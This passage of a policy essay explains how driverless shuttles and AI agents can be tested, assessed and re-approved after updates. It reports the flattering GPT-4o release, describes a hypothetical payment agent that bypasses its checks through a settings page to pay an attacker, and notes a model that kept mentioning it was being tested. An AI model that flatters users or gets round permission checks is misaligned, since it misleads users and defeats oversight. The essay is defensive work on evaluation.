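A trial can also measure the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, after a test with a small share of users suggested that people liked the new version. Some expert testers had felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway. The updated model flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. User approval was a poor way to detect this fault because people often like flattery. OpenAI later said that it should have listened to the testers and would give such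 concerns more weight.

The payment agent could go through stages like the shuttle's. It would first suggest payments for staff to make, then make payments that a person approves, then pay known suppliers small amounts on its own. The approval stage has the same weakness as Uber's single safety driver, because after 500 correct invoices in a row, the person may click "approve" without reading. Testers can check this by inserting a few wrong invoices, with the bank's software set to block them, and counting how many the person catches.

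Staged release works only if the developer can withdraw the model. A company that runs a model on its own computers can do this within hours, as OpenAI did, but nobody can recall every copy of a model once people have downloaded its weights. OpenAI published four versions of its language model GPT-2 over nine months in 2019, from the smallest to the largest. This gave researchers time to look for misuse before the next version, but OpenAI could not take back a version it had already published. The trial of a model with downloadable weights therefore has to happen while the developer still controls access.

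A requirement for staged release could read: "The developer shall release the system in stages and agree beforehand with the assessor on the number of sessions, minimum duration, range of users and failures that would stop the release. The developer shall estimate how many failures go unreported and shall not publish the weights until the last stage is complete."

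## Combining the methods, checking the results and repeating the tests

A developer can complete all four kinds of testing and still have no evidence for an important claim. The shuttle company might prove a rule about the doors, simulate pedestrians, measure braking on a track and drive 50,000 miles in traffic without checking what happens when a van pulls in ahead of the shuttle. A requirement can prevent this if it lists the claims first and then assigns methods to each one.

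### Assigning methods to claims

A claim has to name a situation, a range of conditions and a result. Nobody can test "the shuttle drives safely in traffic", but engineers can test whether it avoids a car that cuts in 8 metres ahead while travelling 20 km/h slower. The developer then divides the claim into parts that could each be false on their own, and picks the method most likely to expose an error in each part:

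| Part of the claim | Method most likely to show that it is false |
|---|---|
| The software makes the right decision in every case within a range | Formal methods |
| The brakes and sensors perform as the engineers assume | Closed-course testing |
| A rare failure stays below a stated rate | Simulation |
| People behave, and situations occur, as the engineers assume | Public-road testing |

Some claims need fewer methods. The rule about the doors needs a proof and a few physical checks, and public-road testing would add little. A claim about how often standing passengers fall needs trials with real passengers, and a proof would not help.

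The European Commission's 2022 regulation on driverless vehicles requires acceptance criteria for both the vehicle's overall risk and each safety-relevant scenario. A drafter should keep both, because a shuttle that handles cut-ins badly could still have a good overall record if cut-ins are rare in the town centre.

### Illustration: a car cuts in ahead of the shuttle

The pass mark in this illustration is the EU rule for vehicles with standing passengers, but the other figures are invented. The company claims that the shuttle avoids any car that cuts in at or beyond the rule's minimum gap, for speed differences of up to 30 km/h.

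The company starts with a proof about the planner. Its engineers assume that the shuttle begins to brake 0.2 seconds after the cut-in, reaches full braking 0.2 seconds later and then slows at 3 m/s². The solver finds a counterexample at a speed difference of 10 km/h, where the shuttle needs 2.12 metres but the minimum gap is 2.05 metres. Tests at 20 and 30 km/h would have missed this failure. The engineers shorten both delays to 0.1 seconds, and the proof then holds for the whole range.

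| Speed difference | Minimum gap under the rule | Needed, first design | Needed, revised design | Needed, revised design on a 7% downhill slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 2.05 m | 2.12 m | 1.70 m | 2.09 m |
| 20 km/h | 7.32 m | 6.81 m | 5.98 m | 7.54 m |
| 30 km/h | 15.80 m | 14.07 m | 12.82 m | 16.35 m |

Closed-course tests then check the numbers in the proof. On level ground, the shuttle brakes at 3 m/s² as assumed. On a 7% downhill slope, gravity reduces this to about 2.3 m/s², and the shuttle hits the dummy car at all three speed differences. The proof is valid, but the braking rate it assumes is too high for that slope. The company can make the software brake harder downhill or remove steep streets from the operational design domain (ODD).

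Track tests can also cover cases that the formula leaves out. The EU's cut-in test includes cars that speed up or slow down after cutting in, and some cut-ins so close that no vehicle could avoid a collision.

Next, the company uses simulation to measure how often the perception software detects a car too late. On level ground, at a speed difference of 20 km/h, the shuttle has 1.3 metres to spare, or about a quarter of a second. The company therefore allows the software to detect the car more than a quarter of a second late in at most one in 10,000 cut-ins. In a million simulated cut-ins with varied vehicles and lighting, this happens 30 times, and the limit allows 100, so the shuttle passes.

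The shuttle records 5,000 cut-ins over several months on public roads, with a safety driver aboard. Engineers compare the recordings with the software's log and find five late detections. None led to a crash, because the gaps happened to be large enough. But the simulation had predicted an average of 0.15 late detections in 5,000 cut-ins, and if that rate were right, the chance of five or more would be less than one in a million. Either the simulated cameras must be better than the real ones, or the simulated traffic must be easier than real traffic.

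The road trial could not have replaced the simulation, because even with no late detections in 5,000 cut-ins, the true rate could have been six in 10,000, well above the limit.

### What to do when methods disagree

The company should not dismiss a failure in one method because the vehicle passed in the other three. It should first check that the conflicting results come from the same software version and the same conditions, because a robot platform that starts a fraction of a second late can make a good vehicle fail. It should then repeat the disputed case physically if that is safe. Here, it could stage the five late detections on the track with the same types of car in the same light.

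If the physical result holds, the company has to correct the simulation or the vehicle, or narrow the claim. It also has to look for other claims that rely on the same mistake. If the simulated cameras detect cars better than the real ones do, they probably detect pedestrians better too, so the company can't rely on its pedestrian results until it has checked them. Until someone explains why the simulated and physical results differ, the company should use the worse one.

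### Illustration: an agent that pays suppliers

The same steps apply to the software agent that pays a company's suppliers, again with invented figures. Its developer claims the agent never makes an unauthorised payment. This claim has two parts, because the agent can pay a fake invoice without exceeding its permissions.

The developer first proves that a small checking program rejects every payment above €500 and every payment to a supplier who is not on the list. It then runs the agent in a sandbox with real banking software and invented accounts. The agent opens a settings page, changes the account number of a listed supplier and pays €400 to an attacker. In the proof, the developer assumed that every relevant action passes through the checking program, but the settings page bypasses it. The developer has to close that route, add it to the model and repeat the proof.

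For payments within the permissions, the developer simulates 50,000 invoices, including fakes, and the agent wrongly pays two. In a limited trial at a real company, where a person approves each payment, staff reject six of 3,000. All six are duplicates, because some suppliers send the same invoice by post and by email. The simulation contained no duplicates, so it did not test how the agent handles them.

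When the methods disagree, the two parts need different rules. A single payment outside the permissions, in any environment, should stop the release, because the developer claimed to have ruled such payments out. For mistakes within the permissions, the developer should report each type separately and use the highest rate found by any method until it can explain why the rates differ.

### Who checks the developer's evidence

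In both examples, an honest developer found its own mistakes. An authority has to plan for developers that don't look for mistakes or don't report them. Part 2 of Annex III to the EU regulation sets out three checks, and the new UN rules add a version of a fourth.

The authority audits the procedures in the company's safety management system and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The company can't get a vehicle approved without a valid certificate. The authority may check again at any time, and must withdraw the certificate if it finds a major problem that the company doesn't fix immediately. It may then also withdraw the approvals of vehicle types that relied on the certificate. An auditor can confirm that someone has the power to stop a software release, but a company with good procedures can still build a poor pedestrian detector.

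**Spot checks of documents.** The company submits a formal set of documents and keeps its most confidential analysis on its own premises, where the authority can inspect it. The authority samples the material to check that the safety argument is "understandable and logical" and that the vehicle's functions implement it. It also checks that the test plans were thorough enough and that the company completed them. For the shuttle, an assessor could pick the cut-in claim and ask where the figure of 3 m/s² came from. If it came from a supplier's brochure, the assessor has found the problem with the slope without a track test.

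**Tests performed or witnessed by a technical service.** A technical service is a test organisation that the authority designates. It checks specific points from the documents by testing selected functions on a track and overall behaviour in real traffic. It also introduces faults into individual units, for example by sending a false sensor signal. The report template has a heading for explaining why the scenarios were chosen, which makes it harder to hide that they were easy. But a technical service that only witnesses a test doesn't see how often the company rehearsed it.

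The UN rules allow, but do not require, confirmatory testing with scenarios that the assessor chooses, and governments and industry have disagreed about its purpose. SAE's *Confirmatory testing/approval of manufacturer’s scenarios* (2026) treats confirmatory testing as a check on the accuracy of the manufacturer's own tests, and would leave any missing scenarios to the manufacturer. The European Commission's *Proposal to explain 8.3.3.1. of the draft UN Regulation* (2026) gives the assessor more freedom to choose scenarios within the ODD, at its boundary or outside it.

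The Commission's version is more useful. Repeating the company's tests can catch false reporting, but finding anything the company overlooked requires new scenarios. Scenarios outside the ODD matter too, because the shuttle has to recognise when it has left the ODD, for example when it starts to snow.

The UN guidance on these points is still a draft. Drafters settled nearly 60 requests for changes at a meeting in Brussels in July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. According to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026), the responsible working party asked in September for the revised text to go to WP.29 for discussion in November, which keeps adoption in March 2027 possible. The UK also pointed out in September that some requirements in No. 185 have no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A drafter can avoid this by numbering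 each requirement and writing its assessment provision beside it.

### When the assessor gets a different result

A 2026 proposal for the UN guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, sets out what would happen if the assessor's test ended in a crash and the manufacturer objected. The assessor would give the results to the manufacturer, which would run the same tests. If the manufacturer got the same result, it would have to develop a remedy and submit evidence that the remedy works. If the results differed, the two sides would discuss the discrepancy and agree on what to do next.

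The proposal is fair to a manufacturer whose vehicle failed because of faulty test equipment. But a system that crashes in one run out of five will pass a single repeat 80% of the time, and the manufacturer could then describe a real fault as a discrepancy. The proposal also leaves open who decides if the two sides can't agree. A drafter should fix the number of repeats in advance, count all the runs, including the assessor's, and let the assessor decide if there is no agreement after, for example, 30 days. The vehicle should stay off the market in the meantime.

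### Independent evaluation of frontier AI models

As of December 2026, developers in the EU and the United States do not generally need an authority's approval to release a frontier model. Outside evaluators examine some models before release, but on very different terms from a technical service:

| | Driverless vehicle in the EU | Frontier model in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Access | The vehicle, the formal documents and the confidential analysis | The developer and the evaluator negotiate it, though the Commission can demand access for its own evaluation |
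| Time | The authority can withhold approval until it has finished | The code of practice suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations |
| Power to delay release | No approval means no sale | The evaluator has none, though the Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model |

Negotiated access can affect what the public learns. When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report before publication. An evaluator that depends on a developer for access to the next model also has a reason to soften its criticism of the current one.

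An evaluator can usually penalize a developer only by refusing to give an opinion, as one did when a model kept mentioning that it was being tested. The developer could still release the model. The White House task force's deadline for hiring external safety auditors may lead to more evaluations, but being hired does not automatically let an auditor delay a release.

A requirement for independent evaluation should therefore cover all three rows of the table. The evaluator needs access to the release version, a version without safeguards, and the model's reasoning where it exists. The minimum evaluation time should start when the developer delivers the final version, since a developer could otherwise use up three weeks on an early version and then replace it. The developer should not release the model before the evaluator has reported, and the evaluator should be free to publish its findings,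 except for dangerous details.

### Self-testing and the shortage of assessors

Developers have good reasons to do most of the testing themselves. They know the system best, they have the equipment, and they can fix a fault on the day they find it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation doubts that any authority can assess a safety case in depth, and it has the same doubt about outside testing. It also told NHTSA that a third party's review still depends on judgement.

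The necessary skills are in short supply. ITF's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), a report from an intergovernmental transport organisation, says that public authorities must keep acquiring skills, which is difficult because those skills are concentrated in the private sector. The EU regulation requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the early version of ISO 21448, but its section on competence mentions neither machine learning nor statistics. An assessor could meet those requirements without being able to tell whether a million simulated cut-ins were weighted correctly. UN experts are still discussing what qualifications authorities and technical services need to assess virtual tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

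However, an assessor doesn't need to match the developer's capacity to check its honesty. If 5% of the passes that a company reports are wrong, repeating ten randomly chosen passes gives a 40% chance of finding at least one error, and repeating 59 gives a 95% chance. These numbers hardly change even if the company has run 100,000 tests. Random repeats are unlikely to reveal one false result among thousands, so the assessor should also choose some tests deliberately, starting with those that support the most important claims.

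Some checks need little cooperation from the developer, as Liu and colleagues showed with their track tests of a Tesla. The ITF wants authorities to keep updating and randomising their test scenarios so that manufacturers can't design for a limited set of them.

Authorities can also share expertise. Under UN guidance on vehicle cybersecurity, an authority should upload its information to a common database at least 14 days before a first approval, so that other authorities can comment. The same arrangement for driverless vehicles would help small countries and make it harder for a manufacturer to benefit from choosing the most lenient authority.

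The developer should therefore run most of the tests, and an independent assessor should choose a few to repeat and add some new ones. Testing by the developer alone is much harder to defend, because the people who decide what counts as a failure also have a release date to meet.

### Which changes reopen an approval

An approval covers the vehicle that the authority examined, but developers keep changing their products. The EU regulation requires the manufacturer to report any change to the sensors or how they are installed, including their position, the material around them and its surface finish, and the authority must then assess the change. Surface finish matters because a new metallic paint on a bumper can weaken the signal of a radar behind it.

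The manufacturer must change a unit's identification when a new software version alters the unit's function under the regulation. Retraining the pedestrian detector on another million images should probably count, unlike changing the colour of the passenger display, but the manufacturer might argue that the detector's function is still to detect pedestrians. The UN has the same difficulty, and its experts have listed "system updates and thresholds" for the next phase of their work, with draft proposals due by January 2029.

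A requirement can reduce such arguments by listing the changes that always count:

| Change | Shuttle | Software agent |
|---|---|---|
| What the system learned | A retrained detector | A new version of the underlying model |
| What it can do | Permission to overtake | Permission to add suppliers |
| Where it works | A steeper street | A new country, with different invoices |
| What protects people from its mistakes | Fewer remote staff | No human approval below €100 |
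| What it depends on | Another maker's brakes | A redesigned banking interface |

The last row includes changes that the developer didn't make. If the agent uses another company's model over the internet, that company may update the model overnight. The developer should either require a fixed version in its contract or run its tests again whenever the version changes.

Small changes can also add up. If each of ten updates makes the shuttle react 0.02 seconds later, none looks important, but together they delay its reaction by 0.2 seconds. The developer should therefore compare each update with the last version that the assessor accepted, not only with the version before it.

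The UK and its vehicle certification agency have asked at the UN whether authorities could approve a driving system separately from the vehicle. A supplier could then sell the same system to several manufacturers without a full assessment each time. The UK's paper lists drawbacks, such as suppliers withholding information and uncertainty about who is legally responsible. Someone would still have to test the system in each vehicle because, for example, a heavier shuttle needs more distance to stop.

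### How regression tests limit the work

Regression tests are earlier tests that a developer runs again after a change to check that the system still does what it did before. Running all of them on a track after every update would be impractical, so the developer can instead repeat every test linked to the changed part, a fixed set of the most important tests and a random sample of the rest. A developer that changes only the door controls, for example, can postpone most of the cut-in tests.

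Rerunning only the tests affected by a change works less well for neural networks than for conventional software, where engineers can trace which functions use the changed code. Retraining a network to recognise scooters can change how it responds to wheelchairs, and engineers can't tell that from the code. After retraining, the developer should therefore rerun the whole set of simulated tests, and repeat track tests only for cases where the result changed or the simulation might no longer be valid.

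The total score can hide new failures. Suppose the old version passes 9,900 of 10,000 simulated scenarios and the new one passes 9,930. The new version may have fixed all 100 earlier failures and introduced 70 others. The developer should report the number of fixed and new failures and explain the new ones, especially if most of them involve children. For systems with random behaviour, the developer needs to run each scenario several times to tell a new fault from chance.

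### The October 2026 proposal to rely on management processes

At an October 2026 meeting of the UN's working group on AI in vehicles, the Netherlands proposed a different solution to the problem of updates. The presentation, as summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, recommends that each manufacturer have an AI management system. Authorities would assess how the company handles data, develops and tests models, controls changes and monitors vehicles in use. This would avoid test procedures specific to AI products and new approvals when a model changes.

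The Netherlands says the system would complement the existing management systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. It is a proposal for discussion, and the summary does not suggest abolishing the vehicle tests in No. 185. The group's own reference document on AI is due in June 2027.

The idea has strong practical advantages. If the shuttle company issues an update every two weeks and each assessment takes six weeks, one product would keep three assessment teams busy all year. The company might delay a fix for a dangerous fault, or bundle it with other changes and so make problems harder to trace. Rules about processes also remain usable when the technology changes, which matters for end-to-end systems, which consist of a single neural network. Japan has told the UN that such systems raise concerns about reproducing results and finding the causes of accidents, so a fixed test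 procedure may suit them badly.

The argument against this is that a good process can produce a bad model. The Alliance, which represents many of the companies that would benefit from fewer approvals, told NHTSA that "process regulation does not establish a safety performance floor". It was objecting to other parts of the UN rules, but the argument applies here too. With a three-year certificate and an update every two weeks, 78 versions could reach the road between two audits.

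Processes can also deteriorate. In April 2026 the UK proposed that the same UN group add several organisational risks to its list, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These include AI safety processes that degrade over time, ineffective control of changes, and too little independence between the people who develop a system and those who verify it. An auditor who visits once every three years could miss all of these problems. Even a working process can fail, as OpenAI's did when the company released the flattering GPT-4o update.

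A management system is therefore a good reason to require fewer new approvals, but not to stop testing the product. A certified developer could release a minor update immediately if the new version passes a set of regression tests that the assessor maintains and keeps partly secret. The assessor would receive the results automatically and could halt the update. Larger changes, such as those in the table above, would still need a new assessment. Most updates would take the assessor only hours, and the authority would have evidence about the version that is on the road.

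### A model clause

The following clause applies this approach to the cut-in claim:

"The developer shall show that, throughout the operational design domain, the vehicle avoids hitting any vehicle that cuts in with at least the gap specified in the annex. The developer shall prove this for the planner, measure the proof's assumptions on a closed course, estimate the rate of late detection in simulation and compare it with the rate in public-road recordings. The developer shall show with 95% confidence that detection is late in fewer than one in 10,000 cut-ins, and shall explain any contradictions between results. An assessor whom the authority appoints and pays shall run scenarios it chooses on the release version. The developer shall not release the vehicle until the assessor accepts the results in writing. After any change to the software, sensors, brakes or operational design domain,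 the developer shall repeat the affected tests and a random sample of tests that the assessor selects, and compare the results with those of the last version the assessor accepted."

The annex would have to define both "late" and the gap. For the payment agent, the drafter would replace the cut-in with an unauthorised payment, the closed course with a sandbox, and the brakes with the agent's tools and permissions.

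A developer can follow this wording and still defeat its purpose. An assessor should look more closely if:

- the braking figure in the proof comes from a supplier's brochure, or from an empty vehicle on level ground
- the company recorded its public-road cut-ins on quiet Sunday mornings
- the failure rate fell just after the company changed its definition of a cut-in
- the company blames every failed track test on the dummy or the robot platform
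- the company removed the steep streets from the ODD for the tests and plans to add them back in the first update
- the company explains each contradiction between methods by adjusting the simulation until it matches, without testing it on new data
- the assessor chose "its own" scenarios from a list that the company supplied
- updates arrive in many small pieces, each just below the size that would need a new assessment
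- the safety case hasn't changed since its first draft, although the tests have found faults
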